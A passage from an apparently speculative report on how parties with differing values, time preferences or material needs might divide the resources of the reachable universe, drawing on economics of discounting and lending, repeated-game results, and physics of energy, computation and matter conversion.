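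One side would hold 99 percent or more of the stars, and the essay admits that there is something troubling about calling this a fair division. But it argues that counting stars is a poor measure of value, as is counting labour or land. By its own valuation, each side would have about 99 percent of what it wanted, and neither would lose anything it cherished. This argument relies on the values people hold now. If people with everyday values came to want the stars after more reflection, they would already have signed them away.

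### Selling galaxies for Earth assets

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In its epilogue, claims on the resources of space are distributed widely, and people can sell them for assets on Earth. Those who care about Earth can trade away galaxies for things they want, while some other people end up owning a great many galaxies. Because people trade in a market, no official has to judge who values what.

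Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the team moved this material out of the main text and into the epilogue and a supplement on space governance. They feared that discussing which auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. The epilogue is more an illustration than a firm proposal. When a reader asked why the delegates did not first have their AIs solve moral philosophy, a member of the AI Futures Project replied that in practice people should mostly hand such questions to AIs, and that the team had wanted to sketch a concrete answer. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the team gives the overall plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

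Another reader doubted that most people would sell their claims. If everyone received about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, the reader argued, there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, even if the rest cared only mildly about their galaxies.

The strength of this objection depends on how mild the interest in galaxies is. Suppose ten billion holders with linear value each have a claim to two galaxies, an equal share of the reachable universe. If a typical holder places 1 percent of the total weight on galaxies and 99 percent on Earth's assets, that holder would sell the claim for anything above about 1 percent of an equal share of Earth's assets. Buyers could therefore acquire nearly all the claims for about 1 percent of the world's wealth. *If the stars were given out today* puts that wealth at $450 trillion in 2022, so each claim would cost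 about $450. If the typical weight on galaxies were 10 percent, the claims would cost 11 percent of the world's wealth. At 50 percent they would cost all of it, and the objection would hold.

Diminishing returns to wealth on Earth would raise the price of galaxies. *Introducing Plan A* describes a citizens' dividend that reaches $1.6 million per person per year in 2035. Someone with that income may have little use for another $450, or even another $45,000, and might keep two galaxies out of curiosity rather than sell them. People whose wants can be fully met are cheap to provide for, but once they have what they need, it is hard to buy anything from them.

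The opposite worry is that people would sell too readily. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the country's industry. A person who cares only about Earth should be glad to get $450 for a galaxy, so a low price is not in itself evidence of a mistake. Selling at that price would be a mistake if the seller badly needed cash or didn't understand what the claim was worth. The dividend deals with the need for cash, and honest AI advisers could help sellers understand the claim's worth, but neither lets sellers predict what they will want in a thousand years.

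This matters because the sale would be permanent. Energy can extend a person's life or run more computation for their mind, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much energy as one. Someone who sells at forty, thinking of galaxies as a luxury, might later want to live for as long as physics allows. In this report's terms, the seller would have had linear value all along and misjudged the weights. The seller's descendants would also inherit the consequences without having agreed to them.

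Tradable claims could also make the years before the division more dangerous. If wealth on Earth can buy galaxies, people have a reason to accumulate as much of it as possible before the market opens, and to oppose safety measures that might slow them. The supplement predicts a similar problem: if people think bargaining power will determine who gets what, they will spend the crucial years competing for that power when they should be cooperating to reduce risks.

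A more basic objection is that claims to distant galaxies might be worthless. *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) says it shows a lack of imagination to believe that company shares will one day buy galaxies, and doubts that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence. The supplement suggests that every probe sent to another star could carry an AI that prevents the colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this idea and argues that enforcement has to be local because news of a violation could take millions of years to reach anyone able to respond.

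Selling a distant claim for Earth assets at least avoids some of the problems of long-distance trade. Forethought imagines Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda, who each agree to use some of their resources for the other's purposes. Earl would struggle to check what Andy was doing, and might keep his side of the deal for two million years before learning that Andy had cheated. If Andy instead bought Earl's claim before leaving, Earl would already have the payment and wouldn't need to know what happened in Andromeda. Both would still depend on someone to protect their property.

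The supplement describes softer versions of the market, including a waiting period before anyone can sell and a distribution in stages, with a tenth of the resources now, another tenth in a century and another in a millennium. Either would give people more time to discover what they want. Staged distribution would also prevent ownership of everything from depending on who was wealthy in one decade, although people with exotic values would have to wait for some of their galaxies.

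A stricter remedy would be to ban sales, as many countries do with human organs. Everyone would keep a share, and no one could buy up the rest. But the ban would also prevent the trades that let people benefit from caring about different places. A person who cared only about Earth would own two galaxies, each with a seven-in-eight chance of never being able to send anything to Earth, and could not trade them for even a small piece of land here.

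## What can patient and impatient parties trade?

Two parties who want the same things in the same places can still gain from dividing resources if one is more willing to wait. For example, someone who sells a distant galaxy for land on Earth may simply want resources sooner, and may not care where they are.

### A handover date

Suppose a resource yields the same flow every year forever, and nobody can store the flow. Two parties value each year's flow linearly, but one discounts at 5 percent a year and the other at 0.5 percent. Their resource weights are spread over dates instead of places. The impatient party places 84 percent of its weight on the first 36 years, while the patient party places the same share on the years after that.

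The ratio of the impatient side's weight to the patient side's is highest today and falls every year, so sorting the parcels by this ratio puts them in date order. Each division on the frontier therefore has a single handover date. The impatient side takes everything before that date and the patient side takes everything after it. If the handover is in year 36, each side gets 84 percent of its maximum, compared with 50 percent if they split every year's flow equally.

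More generally, let *T* be the handover date, *ρ* the patient side's discount rate, and *k* the number of times higher the impatient side's rate is. The patient side gets a fraction *x* = exp(−*ρT*) of its maximum, where exp is the exponential function. The years it receives are worth exp(−*kρT*), or *x*ᵏ, to the impatient side, which keeps 1 − *x*ᵏ. The two sides do equally well when

*x* + *x*ᵏ = 1

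The table solves this for an impatient side that discounts at 5 percent.

| Patient side's discount rate | Ratio *k* | Handover date | Each side's fraction of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2 | Year 19 | 62% |
| 0.5% | 10 | Year 36 | 84% |
| 0.05% | 100 | Year 68 | 97% |

The fractions depend only on the ratio of the two discount rates. If both sides became a thousand times more patient, the handover would come a thousand times later and each would get the same fraction. But the ratio has to be fairly large for both sides to get a large fraction. Two parties with opposite preferences of 3 to 1 between near and far resources can each get 75 percent. Here the same result takes a ratio of nearly 5, because both sides prefer sooner to later and differ only in how strongly.

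When power is unequal, trade favours the patient side. Suppose the patient side, which discounts at 0.5 percent a year, has only a 1 percent chance of winning a contest for everything. The impatient side places 1 percent of its weight on the years after year 92, so it could give up all of them and do as well as it would by fighting. Those years are worth 63 percent of the maximum to the patient side. If the impatient side has the 1 percent chance instead, the patient side would give up no more than the first two years, which are worth about 10 percent of the maximum to the impatient side. Forethought notes that people who don't discount might slowly come to control more of the future by saving more than others, but that trade could give them that control much faster.

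### Trading rounds of a game

Game theorists have studied the same exchange in repeated games, where players face the same situation every round. If two players are equally patient, the payoffs they can reach over the whole game are averages of the payoffs available in a single round. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, showed that players with different discount rates can usually reach better combinations by trading payoffs across time. Sugaya (2015), in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*, explains that the efficient order is to start with what the impatient player prefers and later switch to what the patient player prefers. Sugaya lets all the players become ever more patient while keeping the ratios between their discount rates fixed, and they can still gain from trade, as in the flow model.

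Chen and Fujishige (2013), in *On the feasible payoff set of two-player repeated games with unequal discounting*, proved that the frontier generally moves outwards as the horizon lengthens. In the flow model with rates of 5 and 0.5 percent, each side can get about 56 percent of its maximum if the resource runs out after 20 years, and 71 percent if it lasts a century.

Lehrer and Pauzner also found that many of these trades can't be part of an equilibrium, however patient the players are. At every later date, a plan has to leave each player with at least what that player could secure alone. A strict handover leaves the impatient side with nothing, so that side has a reason to default. If the impatient side could always secure a tenth of the flow, the deal could let it keep that tenth permanently. With rates of 5 and 0.5 percent, an earlier handover, in year 28, then gives each side 78 percent.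 This concession only slightly reduces the gains from trade, but the reduction would be much larger if the impatient side could always secure half.

*Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (Agranov, Kim and Yariv, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment at Princeton that tested whether people make such trades. In each round, a pair could coordinate on an outcome that paid one player 6 points and the other 1, or on the reverse. If they failed to coordinate, both got nothing. After every round, one player had a 30 percent chance of staying in the game and the other had 90 percent, which affects expected payoffs in the same way as discount factors of 0.3 and 0.9. The pairs could chat before they started.

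In 93 percent of these games, one player took the high payoff first, nearly always for two or three rounds, and the other took it from then on. The impatient player almost always went first. If each round is weighted by the player's chance of still being in the game, switching after two rounds gives the impatient player an average of 5.55 points a round and the patient player 5.05. Tossing a coin every round would give each of them 3.5. When both players had a 90 percent chance of continuing, 91 percent of pairs took turns instead. With chances of 30 and 40 percent, only 22 percent of pairs made the trade across time, though the small difference in their chances still helped pairs agree on who should go first.

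No pair in the 30-and-90 games broke an agreement to trade, but the game made agreements easy to keep. A player who refused to switch would have earned nothing unless the partner gave way, and by the fourth round the impatient player had less than a 3 percent chance of still being in the game. By contrast, a party that holds real territory could gain a great deal by refusing to leave.

### Lending

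In the flow model, the resource can't be stored. When storage is possible, different discount rates may create no gain. Suppose the resource is a tank of fuel that neither grows nor decays. Anyone who discounts at all wants to burn it now, so the two sides are dividing a single uniform resource and their different discount rates create no gain. There is also no gain if both can invest the fuel at the same return, because the patient side will invest its half and the impatient side will burn its half, as each would have done with the whole tank. The gain comes from income tied to a later date, such as wages, rent or next century's sunlight, which the impatient side can't get early without a lender.

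The handover in year 36 amounts to a loan. Suppose each side starts with half of the flow. The patient side lends its half for 36 years, then receives the other side's half forever. The implied interest rate is 1.9 percent a year, more than the 0.5 percent the patient side needs and less than the 5 percent the impatient side would pay.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Frank Ramsey (1928) worked out where such lending leads when families live forever and differ only in their discount rates. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate keeps saving, and its consumption rises. A family whose discount rate is above the interest rate spends its capital and then borrows, until it can barely live on what is left after paying interest. Society ends up divided into two classes, with the thrifty "enjoying bliss" and the improvident at subsistence.

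Later economists found that the outcome depends on how much people can borrow. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) assumed that no household could go into debt. The most patient household then owns all the capital in the steady state, and the rest live on their wages, as Mitra and Sorger (2013) recount in *On Ramsey's conjecture*. In a 1982 model by Truman Bewley, where people could borrow freely, the consumption of all but the most patient eventually fell to zero. A limit on borrowing prevents some trades that both sides want today, but it leaves the impatient with wages to live on later.

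Mitra and Sorger proved that if time runs continuously and no one can borrow, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time, whatever the starting distribution. This result has exceptions if households instead decide once per period. In one example, the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, found that less patient people may also hold some capital permanently if new people keep entering the economy with no wealth.

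In all these models, people have diminishing returns to consumption, so the impatient adjust gradually. If they valued consumption linearly, they would sell their future income as soon as someone offered a good enough price. They would not regard this as a loss at the time, because they would be selling what they valued least.

Some donors try to profit from patience without a trading partner. In *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, an interview by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), the economist Philip Trammell argues that donors could often achieve more by investing their money for later generations to spend. At 5 percent a year, a fund grows about 130-fold in a century. Trammell acknowledges risks such as financial losses and changes in society's values, but thinks the benefits outweigh them. Such a high return also depends on most investors being less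 patient than the fund. In Mitra and Sorger's model, the return on capital after depreciation eventually falls to the discount rate of the most patient household.

### A party that does not discount

Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" for a nation to discount later enjoyments. A party that agrees with him doesn't fit the flow model. As the patient side's discount rate falls towards zero, *k* grows without limit and both sides' fractions approach 100 percent. But at exactly zero, an endless flow has infinite value, and so does half of it, so we can't show that the whole is better than half by adding up the value.

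Ramsey avoided the problem by measuring shortfalls. He defined "bliss" as the highest rate of enjoyment a society could obtain or approach, and minimised the total amount by which enjoyment falls short of it over all time. When parties divide a flow, a party's highest rate comes from having all of it. A party that reasons this way would give up the whole flow for the first million years rather than a billionth of it forever, because the first shortfall is finite and the second is infinite.

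This seemingly extreme result follows from assuming that the flow never ends. If it lasts a trillion years, a party that doesn't discount weights every year equally, so the first century is worth one ten-billionth of the total. To a party that discounts at 5 percent, that century is worth more than 99 percent of the total. Even if the handover also delayed the first probes to other galaxies by a century, the patient side would lose only about another two parts in a hundred million, based on the earlier estimate of the loss from a year's delay.

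A party that doesn't discount wants no reward for waiting itself. It would lend a tonne of iron today for a tonne in a million years if repayment were certain and the iron had no better use in the meantime. If it could earn 2 percent elsewhere, it would want 2 percent plus compensation for risk. Ramsey warned that wars and earthquakes can destroy the principal as well as the interest.

Shared risks reduce the gains from trade because they make the patient party act more like the impatient one. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each year of a catastrophe that ends all value for both parties. A party that otherwise wouldn't discount will then act as if it discounted at 0.1 percent, and a party that discounts at 5 percent will act as if its rate were 5.1 percent. The ratio of their rates is 51, and each can get about 94 percent of its maximum. If the annual risk is 1 percent, the ratio drops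 to 6 and each can get only 78 percent.

If a party has linear value, doesn't discount, and can always earn a positive return on investment, then on any given day it does better to wait another day before spending. Unless something ends the growth, it never spends anything and so never gets what it was saving for.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Waiting might let an agent do more computation with the same energy, until the universe stops cooling. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) starts from Landauer's principle, under which the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature of empty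 space will reach a minimum roughly 10³⁰ times lower. A joule saved until then could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits. By this reckoning, the mass of the Earth could power more computation in the far future than the observable universe could today.

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that this is why we see no aliens. Advanced civilisations may be *aestivating* (hibernating through summer) until the universe is cold enough. They would wake once the temperature stops falling, because waiting longer brings no benefit. They might wake sooner, after about 270 billion years, when quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. The gain by then would be a factor of a few hundred million.

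These multipliers are enormous, but the annual return is tiny. Growth by a factor of 10³⁰ over 1.4 trillion years averages about five parts in a hundred billion per year. Even the most patient party in the table above discounts at 0.05 percent a year, ten million times that return, so it would not wait.

Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilisation able to pause itself might discount by the time it experiences, in which case it would not discount for a trillion years of sleep. Two parties with very different discount rates while awake could then both be willing to wait, so much of the gain from a handover date would disappear. That gain would remain if the impatient side cared about calendar dates, or about people who were unwilling to sleep.

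The aestivation hypothesis alone gives no reason to trade fuel, because both sides still want all of it. But matter can also serve as equipment. A sleeping party has no use for its computers, planets or living space for a very long time, and could let someone else use them in exchange for a larger share of the fuel. It could also let others use its starlight. Stars radiate only about 0.07 percent of their mass over their lifetimes, so a party that planned to convert the mass itself into energy later would lose little.

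In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) raise a serious objection to the physics behind the case for waiting. They argue that it assumes a civilisation can get rid of its waste entropy, or disorder, only by releasing it into the background radiation, when today's universe contains many things that are out of equilibrium and can absorb entropy. For example, an engine driven by a hot body and a cold one can erase bits and move the disorder into the colder body until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the bodies are from equilibrium and is the same whether the engine runs now or in a trillion years.

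Sandberg and colleagues had recognised that ordered reservoirs could be used to erase information, but assumed that a civilisation would have to do work to make one unless it found one untapped. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much usable order the universe already contains, and Bennett and colleagues seem to have the stronger case, since so many stars are still burning in cold space. They accept that waiting would be worthwhile once a civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had brought it to one temperature. A civilisation that then used each small drop in the background temperature as it came would gain almost nothing from these drops, while one that waited for the final temperature would gain a great deal.

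If the objection is right, order is like the tank of fuel that neither grows nor decays, and differences in patience create no gain from dividing it. The patient side also has more reason to compete. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation an extra reason to seize as much matter as possible, even inert matter. But a party that doesn't discount may have no reason to hurry, even if it has none to wait. It could still let the impatient side use the equipment first, provided that its own share of the order remained intact.

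### Interest on a long journey

Trade between stars adds travel time to every loan. In *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, written in 1978 and published in 2010, the economist Paul Krugman asks how to charge interest on cargo moving at close to the speed of light, when less time passes on the ship than on the planets. He argues for using the planets' clocks, because the merchant could have bought a bond at home instead of sending the cargo, and the bond's value when the ship returns doesn't depend on how much time has passed on board.

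A fast ship therefore has the same effect as sleep. At 99 percent of the speed of light, about seven years pass on the planets for each year on board, so a bond paying 5 percent a year on a planet grows by about 41 percent per year on board. An impatient person who discounts by experienced time could become a patient investor by taking a long trip on such a ship.

Krugman also shows that competition would equalise interest rates on two planets, provided that people can own assets on both and that the planets are not moving relative to each other. If the inhabitants of one planet are much more patient than those of the other, they won't face a lower interest rate for long, because they can ship goods to the impatient planet, invest the proceeds there and bring back more goods later. Their patience will instead lead them to own assets on the impatient planet.

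Prices will still differ between the planets. If a one-way trip takes *N* years and the interest rate is *r*, the price of one planet's goods relative to the other's is (1 + *r*)²ᴺ times as high at their destination as at home. For planets ten light years apart and ships travelling at almost the speed of light, this factor is 2.7 at an interest rate of 5 percent. At a hundred light years it is about 17,000, and only extraordinarily valuable goods would be worth shipping. An interest rate of 0.5 percent would reduce the factor at a hundred light years to 2.7, so patient societies could trade over much greater distances.

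Almost any interest rate is too high for trade between galaxies. A return trip to Andromeda takes at least five million years, and over that time an interest rate of 0.0001% per year would make imported goods about 150 times as expensive. Impatient buyers on Earth would give almost nothing for a future delivery from Andromeda, so a patient party that wanted resources there would have to offer something already on Earth in exchange.

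## What if the parties need different kinds of matter or energy?

Two parties who want resources from the same place and time may still need different kinds of matter or energy. In Tomasik's example, one faction needs stars for energy and the other needs planets for steel. How long this difference lasts depends on why each party wants the material. People who want rocky planets to live on, as in one of Forethought's examples, should be equally happy with planets built from other material. People who want to preserve a particular wilderness or a beautiful region of the cosmos would refuse a copy, so better technology would not give them a substitute.

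Other parties often lose little by leaving such things alone. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that planets and other solid bodies make up about 0.008 percent of the ordinary matter that a civilisation could reach, stars about 5.5 percent, and the thin gas between galaxies more than 90 percent. A party that only wanted mass could leave every planet untouched and lose less than a ten-thousandth of the total. A living planet also needs its star to keep burning, so a party that wanted to take the star apart would have to wait billions of years. Bennett and colleagues hope that a powerful civilisation would keep a few stars and supernovae as public art, giving up few resources to do so.

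### Recipes with several inputs

Inputs need a different model, because energy may be worthless to a party with no equipment that uses it. Suppose there are 100 units of energy and 100 units of matter. One side's product takes 9 units of energy and 1 of matter, and the other's takes 1 of energy and 9 of matter. Each side values its own product linearly, and doubling both inputs doubles the output.

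A side that wins everything makes 11.1 units of its product before it runs out of the input it needs most, with 89 units of the other input left over. An even chance of winning is therefore worth 5.6 units on average, which is also what a side would make with half of each input. But if the first side takes 90 units of energy and 10 of matter, and the second takes the rest, both inputs are fully used and each side makes 10 units, or 90 percent of what it would make by winning everything.

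With recipes of 3 to 1, the figure would be 75 percent. The additive model gives the same percentages and frontiers for parties with opposite preferences of 9 to 1 or 3 to 1. With fixed recipes, though, the gain also depends on how much of each input exists. If there were 900 units of matter, both parties would run short only of energy, so they would be dividing a single scarce resource and no division could beat the gamble. The same would happen with fewer than about 11 units of matter, because both would run short only of matter.

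Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, studies swarms of structures that catch most or all of a star's light. A larger sphere runs colder, so a computer on it can erase more bits with each joule. Doubling the mass of a large sphere raises the amount of computation by only about 20 percent. By the same formulas, doubling the starlight but not the mass raises it by about 70 percent, and doubling both doubles it. A computing party can therefore replace some of its energy with matter. But any two parties that use this technology have the same recipe for turning matter and energy into computation, so they would gain nothing by exchanging energy for matter, even if they disagreed completely about what to compute.

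Physics gives other reasons to expect similar recipes. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) shows that the minimum energy needed to reset a random bit is the same whether the bit is a large switch, the position of an atom or the spin of a nucleus. Bennett and colleagues point out that a civilisation that wanted to arrange matter into galactic art would draw on the same supply of usable order as one that wanted to compute. A biosphere's recipe is more distinctive because it needs light and area in nearly fixed proportions. It has to stay at around 300 kelvins (27°C), and at that temperature a given area can get rid of only so much heat.

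### Turning one material into another

Differences in inputs would matter less if parties could convert what they have into what they need. *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi, 2025) simulates a fusion power plant with a layer of mercury around the reacting fuel. Fast neutrons knock a neutron out of mercury-198, and the resulting mercury-197 decays into gold. The simulated plant makes about two tonnes of gold a year for each gigawatt of heat, without producing less electricity. Even if we count all of the plant's heat as energy used to make the gold, the total is only about 0.02 percent of the gold's *rest energy*, the energy equivalent of its mass.

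Making gold from mercury is an easy case because the two elements are neighbours in the periodic table. Most ordinary matter is hydrogen and helium, and Sandberg and colleagues put carbon at only 0.46 percent. But fusing light elements into heavier ones releases energy up to about iron, so a party that made its own carbon would gain energy by doing so. Elements much heavier than iron take energy to make, but freeing a neutron in a present-day facility takes only about 30 million electronvolts by Gurses's figures, or 3 percent of the neutron's rest energy. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, imagines probes that make their own heavy elements from gas they collect between galaxies. A shortage of particular elements therefore seems a weak basis for lasting trade.

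The difference between fuel and building material might last longer, depending on how the parties get their energy. The table uses Gurses's figures.

| Source of energy | Share of rest energy released | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Burning hydrogen in oxygen | 0.00000002% | Water |
| Fusing hydrogen | Less than 1% | Helium and heavier elements |
| Matter falling into a black hole that doesn't spin | 5.7% | A heavier black hole |
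| Matter falling into a black hole with nearly the fastest possible spin | 32% | A heavier black hole |
| Annihilation, or evaporation of a black hole | 100% | Radiation |

If fusion is the best available energy source, a party that needs energy and one that needs matter are almost ideal partners. The party that needs energy can fuse hydrogen and hand over more than 99 percent of the original mass as heavier elements, which are probably better for building. If it uses black holes instead, it destroys the material that the other party wants.

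Black holes are attractive sources of energy. *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole* (2021) estimates that the disc of matter falling into a black hole with the mass of a star could give off hundreds of times as much light as an ordinary star. Mai and Yang (2022), in *Using black holes as rechargeable batteries and nuclear reactors*, propose a design that would convert up to 25 percent of the input mass into electricity. Converting all of the mass into energy is more speculative. Black holes evaporate by emitting radiation, but a black hole of five solar masses emits only about 10⁻³⁰ watts. A civilisation would need microscopic black holes, which evaporate far faster. Olson uses this process as an illustration, but calls his estimates of how much matter civilisations could consume, and how quickly, "effectively pure guesses".

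Conversion would change the earlier example a great deal. Only the side that needs energy would benefit, since the other side would keep its matter. The last column of the table gives the largest possible sum of the two sides' outputs, with each output measured as a fraction of what that side would make after total victory. In a contest, the expected sum is 1.

| Energy from one unit of matter | Energy-hungry side's output after total victory | Largest sum of the two fractions |
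|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | 12.1 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 58 | 1.07 |
| 1,500 | 99.5 | 1.00 |

The original division still gives each side 10 units, but the side that wants energy now has more to gain from winning a fight. Once a unit of matter yields a unit of energy, that side expects 10 units from an even fight, so it would demand a better deal. The last row applies if the energy is all the light that stars will ever emit and the matter is the stars themselves, because stars radiate only about 0.07 percent of their mass. Energy is then so plentiful that both sides are short only of matter and have almost nothing to gain from a deal. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) similarly distinguishes a civilisation that lives on a star's light from one that consumes the star's mass. The second can use far more energy, but the available mass still limits how much.

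Dark matter could preserve some of the gain. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that it makes up about 85 percent of the mass within reach. It can't form structures that process information, but they suggest that it might release energy by annihilation. If so, a party that mainly wanted energy could take the dark matter and leave all the ordinary matter to a party that wanted to build. The first would get about 85 percent of its maximum and the second 100 percent. Olson, however, assumes that nearly all dark matter will stay beyond anyone's control. If that's right, both parties would want the remaining 15 percent.

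### Living on waste heat

Two parties can also use the same energy one after the other. Energy that does work eventually becomes heat, which is the same amount of energy in a less useful form. *Life under a black sun* (2016) explains that the Earth absorbs sunlight at about 6,000 kelvins and emits about 20 times as many photons at about 300 kelvins. This heat can still drive an engine if there is somewhere colder to send it.

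Wright calculates that a single sphere at 300 kelvins could turn 95 percent of a star's light into work. Five nested spheres, with temperatures from 1,000 kelvins down to 10, could do work totaling 3.56 times the star's energy output. Energy is still conserved because the work done in each sphere turns back into heat, which powers the next sphere out.

Nesting spheres does not, however, increase the total amount of computation possible at the physical limit. The number of bits that the spheres can erase depends on the total increase in entropy between the star and the outermost sphere, so any computing in an inner sphere reduces what an outer one can do, and two computing parties would be dividing a fixed total. Today's chips are far from this limit. Gurses's figures imply that a modern logic gate uses hundreds of thousands of times the minimum energy at room temperature. Parties with such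 inefficient computers could gain by sharing heat, but the gain would disappear as their computers approached the limit.

A party that wants a biosphere and one that wants computation can do much better. Suppose people live in an inner sphere at 300 kelvins and computers occupy an outer sphere at 30 kelvins. The people can't live at 30 kelvins, so they lose nothing by letting the computers use their waste heat. By Wright's formulas, the computers can do about 90 percent of what they could do with direct starlight, as long as the outer sphere doesn't send heat back inwards. Both parties therefore get almost everything they could have got from the star, even if both value their output linearly.

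The arrangement needs a large temperature difference. If the outer sphere were at 150 kelvins, the computers would lose about half their potential output. At 30 kelvins, the outer sphere would need 10,000 times the area of the inner one, so the computing party would also need a great deal of matter.

### What each region can produce cheaply

The parties in these examples want to make different things, but regions can also differ in what they produce efficiently. The 2026 post *Universes can specialize* applies this idea to an extreme case, civilisations in separate universes that may have different physical laws. They can't communicate, but they cooperate by simulating one another. Each fills its universe with whatever it can produce most efficiently compared with the others, even if its own inhabitants want something else. People who love "widgets" might make diamonds, expecting that diamond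 lovers elsewhere will make widgets. They would have to care about widgets they could never see or receive, and one commenter did not see how anyone could benefit from this exchange.

Within one universe, the parties could exchange the regions themselves. Suppose a given amount of resources makes three diamonds or one widget in the first region, and one diamond or three widgets in the second. If the diamond lovers hold the second region and the widget lovers hold the first, swapping would triple each party's output. Each party therefore weights the regions by how much of its preferred good they can produce, so the diamond lovers place 75 percent of their weight on the first region. But if both parties wanted diamonds, both would place 75 percent on the same region and neither could gain from trade.

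Swapping regions also avoids shipping goods across cosmic distances. Forethought mostly imagines bargains over claims to resources that no one has yet reached, so parties could choose the regions that suit their products before settling there. An advantage in skill would probably not last, because the less skilled party could copy the other's methods. The laws of physics appear to be the same throughout the affectable universe, so lasting differences between regions would have to come from what each contains, such as gas, planets or black holes. These differences matter less if the parties can easily turn one kind of resource into another.

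## What if each side cares how the other uses its share?

Each party in the examples so far has cared only about its own share. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc describes a similar deal between two colleagues, who swap shifts so that the Jewish one works at Christmas and the Christian one works on Shabbat. Each can then keep their own holy day, and neither minds how the other spends the time off.

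Many people care how others use their shares. Someone who likes raspberries should be glad that a neighbour prefers blueberries, because that leaves more raspberries. But as Pelc points out, people with moral beliefs would be best off if everyone shared those beliefs, even if they could make every possible trade with those who don't. For example, a vegetarian would rather live among vegetarians than pay meat-eaters not to eat meat.

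### Objecting to what the other side does

The additive model can account for this concern with a small change. Suppose a resource is worth *a* to a party that holds it, and the other side's use of it would do harm *h* by that party's values. The party wants the resource both to use it and to keep it from the other side, so it bargains as if its weight on the resource were *a* + *h*.

In the 100-to-1 example, the Earth side values all near resources at 100 and all far ones at 1. Suppose it now thinks the galaxy side's plans for the far resources are as bad as its own plans for the near ones are good. Its weight on the far resources rises from 1 to 101, because holding them would also keep the galaxy side from using them. On a scale where total defeat is 0 and total victory is 1, the maximum sum of the two sides' values falls from 1.98 to 1.49. If the Earth side thinks the plans are ten times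 as bad as that, the maximum falls to 1.08, and there is almost nothing to gain from dividing the resources.

Compromise is even harder if each side is appalled by the other's ideal. A reader commenting on *Stratified Utopia* thought it would be impossible between someone who sees the natural world as a pit of suffering and someone who thinks that living in a fully AI-managed environment would be torture. Yet the deep ecologists and animal welfarists in Tomasik's example could both gain from a compromise, because the ecologists cared more about diversity and large animals than about insects. An ecologist could concede much less if they instead agreed with Ned Hettinger, whom Tomasik quotes as writing that respect for nature includes respect for "painful killings".

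The other side could be just as unwilling to compromise. In reply to the reader, the essay's author described a value that equals −1 if there is any suffering on Earth and 0 if there is none. Someone with this value gains nothing from removing most of the suffering and would rather gamble on removing all of it. The author had no good answer to such cases but thought them rare. People who worry about wild animals usually care about the amount of suffering, so what happens in distant galaxies should matter far more to them than what happens on Earth.

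This suggests a deal in which ecologists keep Earth wild and agree that nobody will take wild animals to other galaxies. It would satisfy an ecologist who is attached to Earth's biosphere, and give nearly everything to a welfarist who cares about animals' welfare. But an ecologist who thinks rainforest is good wherever it grows would refuse, because they and the welfarist would want opposite things in every galaxy. The author's reply did not convince the reader, who answered that somebody will lose out in any future because people of both kinds exist.

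The author thought disputes over holy sites were a more common problem. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if someone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make way for it. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up something sacred seems to make them less willing to compromise, but they are more open to exchanging one sacred concession for another. Two religions that claim the same two sites might therefore do better by negotiating over both together, provided each cares more about a different one.

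A party that objects to how the other side would use a resource may not need to own it if the other side promises to avoid the worst uses. If the galaxy side can get 99 percent of what it wants without doing anything that the Earth side finds terrible, such a promise restores nearly all of the gain. Pelc gives the example of a vegetarian who cares little about software and a campaigner for open-source software who cares little about food. For a year, the vegetarian gives up proprietary software and the campaigner gives up meat, a small concession for each. In Forethought's essay on compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that even if most people care little about the welfare of digital beings, a minority who do care could bargain for large improvements, provided that these required little sacrifice.

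The galaxy side might also object to how the Earth side uses its share. By most standards of welfare, people in the inner shells of *Stratified Utopia* would have worse lives than those further out, and the author worries that this is unjust to them. *Stratified Utopia* proposes moving people to an outer shell when they die, if they would endorse this on reflection. Earth would keep its way of life, and death would still be final for those who wanted it to be.

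### Threats

A side that cares little about the resources the other values can also threaten to destroy them with little loss to itself. If a tenth of the near resources were wrecked, the Earth side would lose about 10 percent of its maximum, while the galaxy side would lose at most 0.1 percent of its own, even if it had expected to own them.

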